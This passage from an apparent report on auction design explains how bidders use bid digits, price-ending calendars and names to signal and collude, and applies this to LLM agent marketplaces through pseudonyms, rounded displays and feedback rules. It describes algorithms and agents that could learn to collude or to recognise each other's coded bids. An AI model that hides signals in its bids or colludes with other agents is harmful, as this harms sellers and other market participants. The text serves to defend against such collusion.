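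In *FCC Turns Blind Eye to AWS Auction*, Mark (2006) reports that the commissioners voted unanimously for a compromise in April. The FCC would publish the amount of every bid after each round but withhold the bidders' names unless competition looked strong enough. Before the auction, each bidder uses a deposit to buy eligibility, which is the amount of spectrum it may bid on. The FCC measured competition by dividing the bidders' total eligibility by the amount of spectrum for sale, and would publish the names if the ratio was 3 or more.

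Bajari and Yeo report that the ratio came out at 3.04, so the names stayed public and T-Mobile could see whom to punish. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which wanted anonymous bidding, credits the compromise to Peter Cramton, who co-wrote the study of code bids and was then advising T-Mobile. Four of the qualified bidders never bid, and seven bid once and then stopped. Public Knowledge also cites a calculation by the researcher Gregory Rose that without those eleven, the ratio would have been 2.89 and the FCC would have hidden the names. Rose had no proof that anyone had induced them to take part.

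The ratio was a poor test even if nobody manipulated it. A drop of less than 1.4 percent in total eligibility would have reversed the result. The ratio also measures competition at the start, when bidders have the least reason to retaliate. Bajari and Yeo's graphs show it falling towards 1 during every auction they studied, as bidders give up, and T-Mobile did not attack Columbia until round 117. Because the ratio is an average over the whole sale, it can be high even when only two companies want a particular licence.

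The FCC used the same test for a smaller sale the following year. In *Auction of Phase II 220 MHz Service Spectrum* (2007), it reasoned that anti-competitive tactics are unlikely to succeed when the ratio is at least 3. It also reserved the right to show bidders' names when the ratio was lower if hiding them would be pointless, such as when only two bidders had qualified.

For the 2008 sale of the 700 MHz band, the FCC dropped the test and hid bidders' names regardless of the ratio. One reason it gave in the rules, *Auction of 700 MHz Band Licenses Scheduled for January 24, 2008* (2007), was the risk that bidders would try to keep new competitors out. Established companies can act together against a newcomer only if they know which bids are the newcomer's. Rose claimed that they had done so in 2006, when several of them bid against a joint venture of satellite television companies for the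 same licences and stopped when it did, though such a pattern can have other explanations. The FCC still hid names during Auction 113 in 2026.

### Four auctions compared

Bajari and Yeo looked for signs of collusion in four large FCC auctions held under successively tighter rules. The first was the 1995–96 sale of the C block of personal communications licences, just before the sale of blocks D, E and F. Auction 35 resold many of the same licences in 2000–01 after some original winners failed to pay.

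| | C block | Auction 35 | AWS-1 | 700 MHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts on offer | Any | 9 | 9 | 1 for most licences |
| Names visible | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total bids | 27,763 | 19,798 | 16,197 | 36,418 |
| Bids above the minimum | 48.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| Bids more than 5% above it | 4.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| Bidders raising their own high bid | 2.04% | 0.23% | 0.08% | 0.77% |

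Anonymity did not cause the fall from 48.7 to 1.1 percent, because bidders in Auction 35 could still see names. These figures also overstate the decline in jump bidding. In the C block sale, 91 percent of the bids above the minimum exceeded it by 5 percent or less. Many of these may have been round numbers or attempts to avoid a tie, and the menu did not allow such small additions. The share of larger jumps fell much less, from 4.3 to about 1 percent.

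The figure for 2008 is even less informative. The FCC offered only the minimum amount on 1,087 of the 1,099 licences, so bidders could not bid above the minimum on those. On the other twelve, they could choose from three amounts. Unless the FCC changed the menus during the sale, all ten of the higher bids must have been on those twelve. The FCC had removed the higher amounts because, in its experience, bidders used them more often to signal to rivals than to state their values precisely.

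The small increase in 2008 in the last row has an innocent explanation. The FCC would not sell a group of licences unless the bids on them added up to a reserve price, and it deliberately let the leading bidders raise their own bids to help reach that price.

Bajari and Yeo also checked whether price explained bidders' switches between licences. If a company drops licence X and bids on licence Y because Y is now the better deal, Y must have become cheaper relative to X since the previous round. In the C block sale, a significant share of the switches failed this test in almost every round before round 93. In the 2008 auction, every switch passed in most rounds after round 33. Results for the other two auctions fell in between.

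This suggests more honest bidding, but the test can miss retaliation. T-Mobile's bid on Columbia would pass because T-Mobile added the licence when its price had not moved and dropped it after the price had risen, as a bidder looking for bargains would.

The best evidence on anonymity is therefore their direct search for punishing bids in the last two auctions. They looked for cases in which a company lost its high bid on one licence and, within two rounds, bid on another that its rival clearly wanted and in which it had shown no interest of its own. They then tightened the definition step by step:

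| Definition | AWS-1, names visible | 700 MHz, names hidden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 317 | 275 | −13% |
| Only one possible target and one licence used to punish it | 136 | 78 | −43% |
| The punisher kept it up while the rival kept bidding | 103 | 67 | −35% |
| The punisher never bid on that licence at other times | 38 | 17 | −55% |

Each definition includes the ones above it. Bidders placed more than twice as many bids in 2008, so the drop per bid is larger than the drop in the counts. Under the strictest definition, there were 23 bouts per 10,000 bids in AWS-1 and 5 per 10,000 in the 700 MHz sale.

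The 2008 auction had 17 bouts that fit the definition of retaliation, even though bidders could not see who had placed each bid. A few bidders may have guessed, but most of these bouts were probably coincidences. If so, they indicate how often honest bidding looks like retaliation. At the same rate per bid, AWS-1 would have produced about 8 false alarms, so coincidence would not account for the other 30 of its 38 bouts. Rose, using a method based on Cramton and Schwartz's, found 31 cases of retaliation in AWS-1, of which 13 made the target withdraw immediately. The closeness of the two counts is encouraging, although the rate of coincidences also depends on how many companies want the same licences.

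Bajari and Yeo do not claim that anonymity caused the decline. The two auctions sold different spectrum, and the 2008 auction had reserve prices, package bids on some licences and higher opening prices. The bidders may have found subtler ways to collude, or there may have been no collusion in either sale. The smaller menu is less likely to explain the drop in retaliation, because a company can punish a rival with a minimum bid. Since the comparison includes only one auction of each kind, the case for anonymity depends as much on the logic of punishment as on these counts.

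### What honest bidders lose

Small companies complained the loudest in 2006. Jonathan Adelstein, one of the commissioners, said he had heard that hiding names would protect small companies from the large carriers' tactics, but the small companies told him they needed to know who else was bidding. MetroPCS, a mobile company, repeated this argument before the 2008 sale. A small firm that wants to borrow money for a licence can reassure its lenders by pointing to a well-known company that is bidding nearly as much. A price without a name is weaker evidence, since the bidder may have made a mistake.

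The FCC answered that bidders now relied less on one another's judgement, because ten years of auctions had given them many prices to go by. In its 220 MHz rules, it also argued that publishing every bid amount, including losing ones, would tell bidders what others thought a licence was worth. That answers only part of the complaint, because lenders also care who placed each bid.

Michael Copps, another commissioner, feared that in the worst case hiding names would lead to fewer bidders and less revenue. But the 700 MHz sale in 2008 had 214 qualified bidders and raised $19.0 billion, compared with 168 bidders and $13.7 billion for AWS-1. The increase should not be credited to anonymity, because the spectrum was better, but anonymity evidently did not deter bidders.

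Cramton, by then writing for AT&T, argued that anonymity would make the allocation less efficient. Bidders' names can matter to efficiency when the value of an item depends on who wins the others. Marshall and Marx, in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion*, give the example of technical standards. If a company can see which technology its neighbours will use, it knows whether its customers' phones will work in those areas and whether equipment will be cheap. The FCC replied that newer technology was flexible enough to make this less important.

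This objection is stronger in some markets than in others. An agent buying computing time hardly needs to know who buys the next hour, but an agent choosing a supplier whose software must work with everyone else's needs to know who is bidding. An operator could meet that need by publishing the technical standard each bidder uses instead of its name, though this would identify any bidder that is the only one using its standard.

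### What a cartel does with the register

The colluding bidders discussed so far had no explicit agreement. A cartel with one can also use bidders' names to stop its own members from cheating. Marshall and Marx analyse cartels in which only the member that wins an item pays the others, as in many that US authorities prosecuted.

Suppose three members of a cartel value an item at $100, $80 and $60, nobody else wants it, and the seller will accept $10. In honest bidding, the first member would win and pay $80. The cartel tells the other two to stay out, so the first can buy the item for $10. The winner then owes the cartel $70, the difference between the second-highest value and the price, and the cartel divides such payments among its members.

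The winner can avoid paying the $70 if it has secretly registered a second account. It bids through that account, pays the seller $10 and lets the others believe that an outsider won. Because all the members can foresee this, the scheme fails. But if the operator publishes who owns each account, the cartel can catch the cheat, and the scheme works again.

Publishing the list of accounts without naming their owners helps a cartel less. If all the bidders belong to the cartel, they can detect cheating by counting the accounts. For example, if there are three members and four accounts, somebody is cheating, and the members can go back to competing. If there are also outsiders, the members can't tell from the count whether anyone is cheating, unless the outsiders can convince them which accounts belong to outsiders.

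Marshall and Marx also find that replacing names with labels is not enough to stop a cartel if bidders can see which label is leading during an ascending auction. Cartel members can tell each other their labels and agree to bid up to their full values against any label that nobody has claimed. A member using a secret account would then still have to pay $80 and would gain nothing by cheating, so the cartel survives. To prevent this, the operator has to hide which account is leading, as the FCC did in 2008.

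These results apply to one-time sales of a single item. They also depend on how the cartel collects its money. A cartel that can make members pay before the auction, whatever the outcome, does not need to know who won, so rules about disclosing names will not hurt it. Marshall and Marx expect hiding information to do little against large international cartels, whose members deal with each other constantly.

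The FCC discloses part of the register because it forbids competing applicants to discuss their bids, and they can't obey that rule without knowing who their competitors are. Before the 2008 sale, it sent each applicant a letter listing the others that had applied for licences in the same areas. A marketplace could avoid this disclosure by forbidding participants to discuss their bids with anyone else in the market.

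An operator that hides names can also cheat more easily, for example by inventing a rival bidder to push up the price. Marshall and Marx think that automated bidding reduces this danger and that publishing the full results afterwards lets outsiders check for it. But whoever controls the software could still cheat, so publishing the results matters more when the operator is a private company that benefits from high prices.

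### How names leak back

The FCC meant its first spectrum auction to be anonymous, so it identified bidders only by account number. But the bidders placed their bids in booths in the same building, and they matched numbers to bidders by watching who entered a booth just before a bid appeared.

Bidders can also identify themselves on purpose, so anonymity is of little use while they can choose their own digits. NorthCoast's 011 and GTE's keypad digits would have revealed who was bidding even in an auction without names. USWest needed no signature, because the 378 in its Waterloo bid identified the dispute over Rochester, which was all McLeod had to know.

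Figures that the operator calculates can also reveal who placed a bid. In the FCC's 2008 auction, small companies were entitled to a discount on their bids, and the nationwide D block licence had a reserve price of $1.33 billion. If the FCC had compared the reserve price with discounted bids and announced that a high bid of $1.5 billion was not enough, everyone would have known that the bidder was a small company. They might also have known which one, since there might have been only one small company able to bid that much. The FCC compared the reserve price with the full bids instead. It also told applicants not to choose company names that referred to the licences on offer.

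The best-documented leak comes from the electricity market in Alberta, Canada. Power companies there offer blocks of electricity for each hour at prices from $0 to $999.99 per megawatt-hour. The market's operator published all the offers without names about ten minutes after each hour ended, and added the names 60 days later. It had published the nameless offers since July 2000, according to *Offer Price Information and the Exercise of Market Power* (Olmstead, Ayres and Lomas, 2021). Companies could change their offers until two hours before delivery, so what they learned about one hour could affect their prices for power delivered three hours after that hour ended.

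In August 2013 the province's Market Surveillance Administrator alleged that large producers were tagging their offers with recognisable patterns and using the report to raise prices. The Administrator did not publish the patterns. In *Information and Transparency in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2018), Brown, Eckert and Lin looked for them in the offers above $100, which is more than any plant's running costs.

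TransCanada, the largest producer, chose the cents in its prices according to the date. On the first of the month, its prices ended in 6, 15, 24, 33, 42, 51 or 60 cents. The set of endings shifted by one cent or ten every day, and the cycle restarted after seven days. This pattern fitted 86.5 percent of the company's offers above $100. A rival that attributed every matching offer to TransCanada would have been right 82 to 87 percent of the time.

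The pattern began in May 2010, just after the surveillance body declared that a company may use its market power as long as it acts alone. It stopped in August 2013, when the same body published its allegations. The operation of power stations does not explain this timing.

Capital Power used a different pattern. In about a tenth of hours, it priced a series of blocks exactly one dollar apart, for example from $936 to $942. Its prices were higher in those hours. At busy times it normally offered more than 75 percent of its electricity below $800, but only about 45 percent when it used the pattern. Most rivals could not have relied on the pattern to identify Capital Power, since only about a third of the offers that fitted it were Capital Power's. They would have confused Capital Power with ATCO, which often asked similar round prices. ATCO could have picked out Capital Power's offers with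 80 percent accuracy because it knew which offers were its own.

Some companies may have been unintentionally recognisable by the size of their blocks. Among the high-priced offers, 92 percent of the 51 megawatt-hour blocks came from Capital Power and 89 percent of the 46 megawatt-hour blocks came from ATCO. These sizes may just reflect the capacity of a generator. Rounding the prices would have removed TransCanada's calendar but left the block sizes visible.

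Brown and colleagues found signs that two large producers adjusted their offers in response to the published report, and that one of them reacted differently to different rivals, which it could do only if it could tell them apart. The regulator, the Alberta Utilities Commission, ended the report's publication in May 2017. It concluded that the report had helped companies exercise market power and could be used for signalling, but that the evidence did not prove coordination in any specific instance. The hearing had hardly dealt with the patterns, so the regulator left the allegation of tagging undecided.

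Revealing the names after a delay made bidders easier to recognize, because a company that suspected a pattern could wait 60 days and check whether it was right. Revealing names at the end of a one-off spectrum auction does little harm, but in a market that runs every hour with the same participants, bidders can use yesterday's names to help identify who placed today's bids.

### Accounts, styles and pseudonyms for agents

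LLM agents will probably trade in markets more like Alberta's than like a spectrum auction. It seems that no one has tested whether they can recognise one another by their bids, but a simple calculation suggests that they could. Suppose there are ten equally active agents, one of which follows TransCanada's calendar as often as TransCanada did, while the others choose their price endings at random. Seven of the hundred possible endings fit the calendar on any given day, so the others match it 7 percent of the time.

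| Matching bids known to come from the same agent | Chance that it is the one with the habit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58% |
| 2 | 94% |
| 3 | 99.5% |

Knowing that the bids come from the same agent makes this so quick. A permanent pseudonym lets rivals link an agent's bids, so it offers almost no protection to an agent with a recognisable style. A menu of amounts removes habits of this kind, but an agent may still be identifiable by the items it wants, the quantities it orders or how fast it responds.

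Agents that run on the same model might be harder to tell apart, much as ATCO's offers made Capital Power's harder to identify. But the agents might still recognize each other's bids. ATCO could tell which offers were Capital Power's because it knew its own, and an agent may similarly be good at spotting bids like those it would have made itself.

Duplicate accounts are a bigger change. A telecoms company had to set up another legal entity to bid twice, but an agent's owner may be able to open a hundred accounts in a minute. Marshall and Marx argue that secret accounts are useful because they let cartel members cheat. Owners can also use them to simulate competition. Russia's auctions of oil and gas leases required at least two registered bidders, and many of those with exactly two ended after a single bid. Marshall and Marx conclude that the only real bidder had often registered twice or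 found someone else to register as the second bidder.

A throwaway account could also make retaliation cheaper, because its owner can abandon it rather than pay for an unwanted win. An operator can prevent this by asking for a deposit that covers the loss if a winner refuses to pay. It can also verify who owns each account and count an owner's accounts as one bidder when it measures competition. If it hides ownership from the other bidders, a cartel still cannot tell whether its members are cheating.

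Reputation is harder to reconcile with anonymity. A buyer wants to know whether a seller usually delivers, and a record of past deliveries is useful only if it stays with the same seller. But a detailed record can identify the seller, because only one seller in the market may have 1,312 completed orders and a score of 4.87. The operator can instead group sellers by reliability and show only the group. If it sorts 30 sellers into three equal groups, each seller is hidden among ten. The operator can also admit only sellers above a certain standard and show no ratings.

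Giving every agent a new pseudonym for each session is a reasonable compromise. The operator keeps each agent's permanent identity and reputation on record, and tells a buyer and seller who they are dealing with once they have a contract. All pseudonyms have to change at the same time, because otherwise rivals could easily match one that disappears with the one that replaces it. Sessions also have to be short, since the table shows that three bids can be enough to recognise a strong habit.

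Even then, the pseudonyms should not appear next to the bids while bidding is open unless the participants need them. Within a session, they would let a cartel distinguish its own members from outsiders. They would also let an agent that has just lost an item follow the winner to the next one and punish it there, without knowing the winner's real name.

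## Deciding what bidders see during and after the auction

Even if the operator hides bidders' names, it still has to decide which amounts, prices and quantities to show, how precisely to show them and when. It could publish every bid, only the best bid, only total demand and the next price, or nothing until the sale is over. Showing less gives bidders less room to pass messages, but honest bidders may need some of the same numbers to work out what an item is worth or how to bid.

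### What the FCC shows

The FCC used two of these policies on similar spectrum within a few months. Auction 101, which ended in January 2019, was a simultaneous ascending auction. Auction 102, which ran from March to May that year, was a clock auction. The joint rules that the FCC adopted in 2018 kept bidders' names secret in both sales but showed different numbers after each round:

| | Auction 101 | Auction 102 |
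|---|---|---|
| Individual bids | Every amount on every licence | None |
| Demand | Number of bidders on each licence | Total number of blocks wanted in each area |
| Prices | Minimum bid for the next round | Last round's price and the next one |

In Auction 101, rivals could read the amount of every bid, including losing bids, so a bidder could use any freedom it had in choosing an amount to send hidden messages. In Auction 102, rivals mostly saw a bidder's choices only as part of a total.

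Auction 113 followed the clock policy. According to the FCC's *Auction 113 Technical Guide* (2025), everyone would see three numbers for each licence after a round: how many bidders wanted it, its current price and its clock price for the next round. Each bidder would also learn privately which licences the system still counted in its demand and how much spectrum it could still bid for. With 200 licences, that makes 600 public numbers per round. The FCC's *Auction 113* results page lists 72 rounds and 17 qualified bidders.

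The FCC shows no live bidding data while a round is open, and in July 2026 it proposed the same policy for its next clock sale, Auction 115. Once bidding ends, the FCC releases the bids with the bidders' names but never the proxy instructions. Those instructions could show how much more a winner would have paid, and rivals might use that against the winner in a later sale.

Secrecy rules must also apply to the bidders. In 2018, the FCC warned applicants that telling each other unpublished information, such as withdrawn bids or lost eligibility, could break its ban on sharing bidding strategies.

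### Exact bids, rounded displays

An operator can often narrow a channel with almost no downside by accepting exact bids and displaying rounded ones. Suppose two agents bid $313,378 and $313,902 for the same item. The system compares the exact amounts to pick the winner, but the public record shows a high bid of $314,000, so no rival sees the code 378. If the agents had instead chosen from a menu of permitted amounts, they might have tied, and the system would have had to draw lots.

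The operator should round up. If it rounded down to $313,000, a rival might offer $313,500, and the system would have to refuse. The rival would then know that the hidden bid was higher, and could recover all three missing digits with about ten such probes. The operator must also base the next minimum bid on the rounded figure, as in the earlier example.

Rounding to a fixed number of dollars leaves room for a code on expensive items, as with the exit prices in Auction 113. Writing a market number as thousands of dollars adds an average of only $246,000 to a bid, or 1.4 percent of $18 million. Rounding to a percentage of the price avoids this.

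The same approach would stop the last bidder to leave Auction 113 from setting the public price. In the earlier example, C left at $213,000 and A was willing to stay at $220,000. The operator could tell only A that its price was $213,000 and show everyone else $220,000 until the sale ended. A newcomer willing to pay $216,000 would then stay away, but it would have lost to A anyway. The seller might lose up to $7,000 of revenue, but the licence would still go to the bidder with the higher value.

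### Total demand

Publishing total demand instead of individual bids can still reveal what a rival bid. In Auction 115, the FCC plans to sell eight interchangeable blocks in each of 406 areas and to publish total demand in each. If the total in an area is ten blocks, a bidder that wants five knows that its rivals want the other five. If it has only one rival there, it knows that rival's exact bid. With several rivals, it sees only their combined demand, so changes in other bidders' quantities can obscure a message that one rival sends through its own.

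A bidder can also use the total to work out how to end the sale. Suppose it is bidding for five blocks, values each at $100, and the price is $60. Total demand exceeds supply by two, so it can give up two blocks and keep three, for a profit of $120. If it holds out for all five and its rivals don't give way until the price reaches $80, it makes only $100. It therefore cuts back, as the bidders did in Cramton and Schwartz's two-item example. If the operator had announced only that demand was too high, the bidder would not have known that giving up two blocks would end the sale.

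The total also helps honest bidders judge how far a price will rise and whether to move their money to another area. An operator could compromise by publishing excess demand in bands, such as "one to three blocks", which would leave bidders less sure of how much to cut.

### How long to wait

A message is useless if it arrives after the rival's last chance to react. McLeod would have had no reason to stop bidding on Rochester if it had first seen the digits 378 after the auction closed. But a rival's last chance to react may come in a later auction. The FCC withheld bidders' names and individual bidding records from Auction 101 for four months, until Auction 102 was also over, because many companies might bid in both.

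The mobile company US Cellular objected that bidders in Auction 102 needed the records to value their licences. The FCC answered, much as it had in 2007, that bidders could learn enough from the anonymous bids and final prices.

Agent marketplaces may have no last sale, so it matters whether delay also weakens collusion that needs no messages. In the earlier model of *n* bidders who hold out together, a bidder that cheated took the whole gain once before the others noticed. If publication is their only way of noticing and it comes *k* auctions later, the cheat takes the gain *k* times. Holding out then pays only if

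δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*,

where δ is again the value a bidder puts on income in the next auction relative to income today.

| Auctions before the others notice | δ needed with two bidders | δ needed with five bidders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

Fast auctions make these thresholds easy to meet. An owner that discounts income by 10 percent a year values income a minute from now almost as much as income now. To end collusion between two such bidders, the operator would have to delay publishing results by 6.6 years, however often it held auctions. Delay is more promising if agents care only about their profit within a session, because the operator can withhold the results until the session ends. Even then, an agent may notice cheating from its own results, especially if it has only one rival.

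### What honest bidders learn from each other

The classic argument for openness comes from Milgrom and Weber's *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (1982). Their linkage principle applies to the sale of one item when bidders' estimates of its value tend to rise and fall together. The more closely the price depends on information related to the winner's own estimate, the more the seller can expect to earn. This implies that a seller should commit to revealing what it knows, and that an open ascending auction should raise at least as much as a sealed one, since bidders can learn from each other as the price rises.

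An example shows where the extra money comes from. An item is equally likely to be worth $100 or $200 to whoever buys it. Two bidders each run a test that gives the right answer three times out of four. They compete in a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

In equilibrium, each bidder bids the item's expected value assuming the other bidder's test gave the same result as their own. After two low results there is a 90 percent chance that the item is worth $100, so a bidder with a low result bids $110. By the same reasoning, a bidder with a high result bids $190.

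Now suppose a third company, no longer competing, ran the same kind of test, and its earlier bid shows the result. The operator can publish that bid or hide it:

| The two bidders' tests | Chance | Average value | Price if hidden | Average price if published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 5/16 | $110 | $110 | $110 |
| One low, one high | 6/16 | $150 | $110 | $114.29 |
| Both high | 5/16 | $190 | $190 | $190 |
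| Average | | $150 | $135 | $136.61 |

The gain comes entirely from the middle row, where the losing bidder sets the price. It bids $110, as if both tests were low, which is too pessimistic. A published high result raises its bid to $125, and a published low result reduces it only to $104. If the operator could publish many more such bids, the average price would approach the full $150.

The bidders learn only one bit from the third company, which is whether its test came out high or low. The seller would get the same $1.61 if the display rounded off the final digits.

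### Where the principle fails

In a second-price or clock auction, bidders who already know what an item is worth to them have no reason to change their bids when they see their rivals' bids. Publishing the bids therefore gives the seller no benefit to offset the risk of signalling.

An operator may also know something about the item that affects bidders differently, such as whether a computing job suits their hardware. Suppose each bidder's value is spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and only the operator can tell bidders their values. If it says nothing, everyone bids the average, 0.5. If it tells each bidder its own value, the averages in a second-price auction are:

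| Bidders | Price if they know nothing | Price if they know their values | Winner's value if they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

The information always improves the allocation, since a winner picked at random would have an average value of only 0.5. But with two bidders it cuts the seller's revenue by a third, because one of them learns that it has little competition.

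The principle can also fail when a seller offers several units and bidders want more than one. Perry and Reny constructed an example in *On the Failure of the Linkage Principle in Multi-Unit Auctions* (1999) in which revealing information lowers revenue. A more familiar danger is that bidders use what they see to divide the items, as in the spectrum auctions.

### Experiments with people

In *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions* (1986), Kagel and Levin tested how public information about an item's value affects the seller's revenue. The winner's curse is that the winner tends to be whoever overestimated the item most. Groups of three or four experienced bidders mostly avoided the curse, and public information raised revenue, as the linkage principle predicts. Groups of six or seven bid too aggressively and lost money, and the same information lowered revenue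 because it corrected their overestimates.

LLM agents may behave more like the larger groups. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* tested five models in auctions of items with a common but uncertain value. All five showed a stronger winner's curse in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, than in second-price auctions. People show the same pattern. Their bids missed the theoretical benchmark by 47.6 percent of the average benchmark bid in first-price auctions and by 18.2 percent in second-price ones. An operator that gives such agents better information may therefore collect less, although the agents' owners would be less likely to overpay.

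The same study compares clock auctions with sealed bidding under equivalent payment rules. People's bids were off by 9.3 percent in the sealed version, 5.8 percent in a "closed" clock auction and 3.5 percent in an open one. If "closed" means that bidders could not see their rivals leave, most of the improvement came from the clock and the rest from watching rivals. These figures are reconstructed from published averages, so their ranking is more reliable than their exact values.

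Showing people the bids after a sealed auction has had mixed effects. In *Information Disclosure in Auctions* (2002), Dufwenberg and Gneezy found that bidders competed less when they could see the losing bids from earlier rounds. In *Auctions with Anticipated Regret* (2007), Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay found that people bid more when they knew they would learn the winning bid if they lost. A larger experiment by Katuščák, Michelucci and Zajíček, *Does Feedback Really Matter in One-Shot First-Price Auctions?* (2015), found no systematic effect of such feedback.

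### Algorithms that bid too little when told too little

Feedback can matter a great deal for simple learning algorithms. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two algorithms that each valued an item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. They ran 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each. The final price averaged 0.95 in second-price auctions and 0.24 in first-price auctions where the algorithms learned only whether they had won.

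Both bidders used Q-learning. The algorithm estimates the long-run profit from each possible bid. It usually makes the bid with the highest estimate, occasionally tries another at random, and then updates only the estimate for the bid it made. It has no memory of what its rival did and cannot plan to punish it.

Low bids can survive anyway. In simplified form, with scores expressed as profit per auction, the cycle goes like this:

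1. Both algorithms bid 0.30. Each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average.
2. One of them happens to try 0.35. It wins every auction, earns 0.65 and keeps bidding 0.35.
3. The other now earns nothing at 0.30. It tries different bids until it also reaches 0.35, where each earns 0.325.
4. The algorithm that moved first still has a score of 0.35 for bidding 0.30, because it has not tried that bid since. As its score for 0.35 sinks towards 0.325, the old bid looks better again.
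5. It returns to 0.30. If the other tries a low bid at around the same time, both rediscover that low bids pay, and the cycle starts again.

A winner in a first-price auction also has a reason to lower its bid until it is just above its rival's, so their bids tend to converge again at a low level. In a second-price auction, the winner's bid does not affect what it pays, so it has no such reason. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested this explanation by adding an artificial pull towards lower bids, and second-price auctions then produced low bids too. Restricting the algorithms to small experiments made little difference, so the bids were not low because the algorithms failed to find profitable raises.

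Banchio and Skrzypacz then told each algorithm the lowest bid that would have won. It could now work out what every possible bid would have earned and update all its scores at once. This is how the scores change when the rival bids 0.35:

| Own bid | Score without feedback | Profit it can calculate with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.35, left over from earlier | 0 |
| 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 0.40 | Whatever it earned when last tried | 0.60 |

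The outdated score for 0.30 quickly falls, and 0.40 becomes the obvious next bid. The rival uses the same kind of table to choose its bids, and the two outbid each other until they reach about 0.90. They stop there because sharing the wins at 0.90 earns each bidder 0.05 on average, the same as winning every time at 0.95.

Google made a similar choice in 2019. When it moved its display-advertising auctions from second-price to first-price rules, it began telling losing bidders the winning bid and telling the winner the highest losing bid.

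Hiding this information also makes honest learning slower. *No-regret Learning in Repeated First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints* (2022) gives guaranteed limits on how far a learning bidder falls short of the best strategy over T auctions. The limit grows roughly as T^(1/2) with full feedback, and roughly as T^(7/12) if the bidder sees only the highest bid, which is its own whenever it wins. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limits over a million auctions are 1,000 with full feedback and about 3,160 without it.

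### Why the result may not carry over to LLM agents

*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the drift to low bids depended on the algorithms' starting scores, which Banchio and Skrzypacz had set unrealistically high to encourage experimentation. When Q-learning faced a different learning algorithm, both bid significantly higher. A market with varied agents may therefore need the extra feedback less.

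However, Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that algorithms able to remember recent bids might use this feedback to collude. LLM agents are likely to have this ability, since an owner can include past results in the prompt.

Secrecy would not necessarily stop bidders from colluding, because two bidders can take turns winning even if each learns only whether it won. In a first-price auction, the bidder whose turn it is to lose can either wait and win every second auction from the next one on, or outbid the other now and end the arrangement. If the full gain from winning cheaply is 1 and the discount factor is δ, waiting is worth δ/(1 − δ²), which is at least 1 when δ is 0.62 or more. In a second-price auction, almost any δ is enough, because the designated winner can bid almost its full value without paying more, which leaves almost nothing for a rival that breaks the agreement.

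*InfoBid* (Yin, 2025) simulates auctions with LLM agents to test a different kind of disclosure, varying what the operator tells each agent about its own value. Ten GPT-4o agents bid in second-price auctions, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each setting ran for 100 auctions, and the agents did not learn from one to the next.

Agents that knew their exact value always bid it. Agents told only that their value was in the high group tended to bid below their own estimate, while those told only that it was in the low group tended to bid above theirs. Also telling agents their group's average value made their bids steadier. The seller earned most when it told a small group of agents with the highest values their group's average and told everyone else their exact values.

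The agents' explanations never mentioned what rivals might bid. That makes sense in a second-price auction, where a bidder should bid its value whatever the others do, but it doesn't show how the agents would use information about rivals in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. Testing Banchio and Skrzypacz's remedy on LLM agents would require repeated first-price auctions, some that tell bidders the lowest bid that would have won and some that don't, and agents that can read their past results.

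In one of Yin's examples, an agent that was told its group's average was 0.6657625810811798 bid exactly that number. If the operator had published the bid, a rival that knew the average could have seen which group the agent was in. Operators should therefore round the figures they give to agents as well as the bids they publish.

### What to show and to whom

For each number, the operator can ask whether an honest bidder would bid differently after seeing it. If not, the operator can withhold the number until nobody can react to it. If so, the operator should show it only to the bidders who need it, and no more precisely than they need.

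| Information | Shown privately to each bidder | Shown to everyone while bidding continues | Shown to everyone later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bidder's own result | Exact wins, quantities and payments, at once | Nothing | Full records after a one-off sale, rounded summaries in a repeated market |
| Price | The exact price it owes | The next price, calculated from rounded figures | Final prices, rounded if the same bidders will meet again |
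| Demand | The quantity it still holds | The total, or a band | The total |
| Rivals' bids | In repeated first-price auctions, the lowest winning bid, rounded | Nothing if bidders know their own values; a rounded summary if they are unsure | As for a bidder's own result |

The lowest winning bid needs particular care because it is always somebody's bid. If an agent has only one rival, private feedback reveals that rival's bid as reliably as a public notice would. Rounding limits how much information the feedback can carry. Banchio and Skrzypacz's algorithms needed only 19 levels to compete, or about 4.25 bits per auction, but that still adds up to 425 bits over 100 auctions.

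The operator could instead report once, after all 100 auctions, how often each level would have won. An agent could still calculate the average profit from every bid, and the report could carry at most about 69 bits, enough to name seven of the FCC's markets. To send that much, the sender would have to control nearly all the winning bids, and it could not get a reply until the next report. Banchio and Skrzypacz gave their algorithms feedback after every auction, so an operator would have to test whether agents still compete when they get feedback only once every 100 auctions.

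## Sealed bids and protocols that leave no choice of message

The strictest information policy shows bidders nothing until the auction is over, so a bidder can't use a bid to threaten a rival or offer it a share. Sealing bids works best in a single auction, and it creates new problems.

### Why watching makes collusion easier

In Cramton and Schwartz's open auction, two bidders with values spread evenly between $0 and $100 split two identical items at a price of zero. In a sealed-bid version, each bidder submits a bid for each item, the two highest bids win, and each item sells for the highest losing bid.

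A bidder with a value of $80 can bid honestly, at $80 for each item, or it can ask for only one by bidding $80 and zero. Its expected profit depends on the rival's choice:

| | Rival bids honestly | Rival asks for one |
|---|---|---|
| Bids honestly | $64 | $64 |
| Asks for one | $32 | $80 |

If both bid honestly, the bidder with the higher value wins both items and pays the other's value, which is efficient. If both ask for only one item, each gets one for free. Both outcomes are stable because neither bidder can gain by changing only its own bid.

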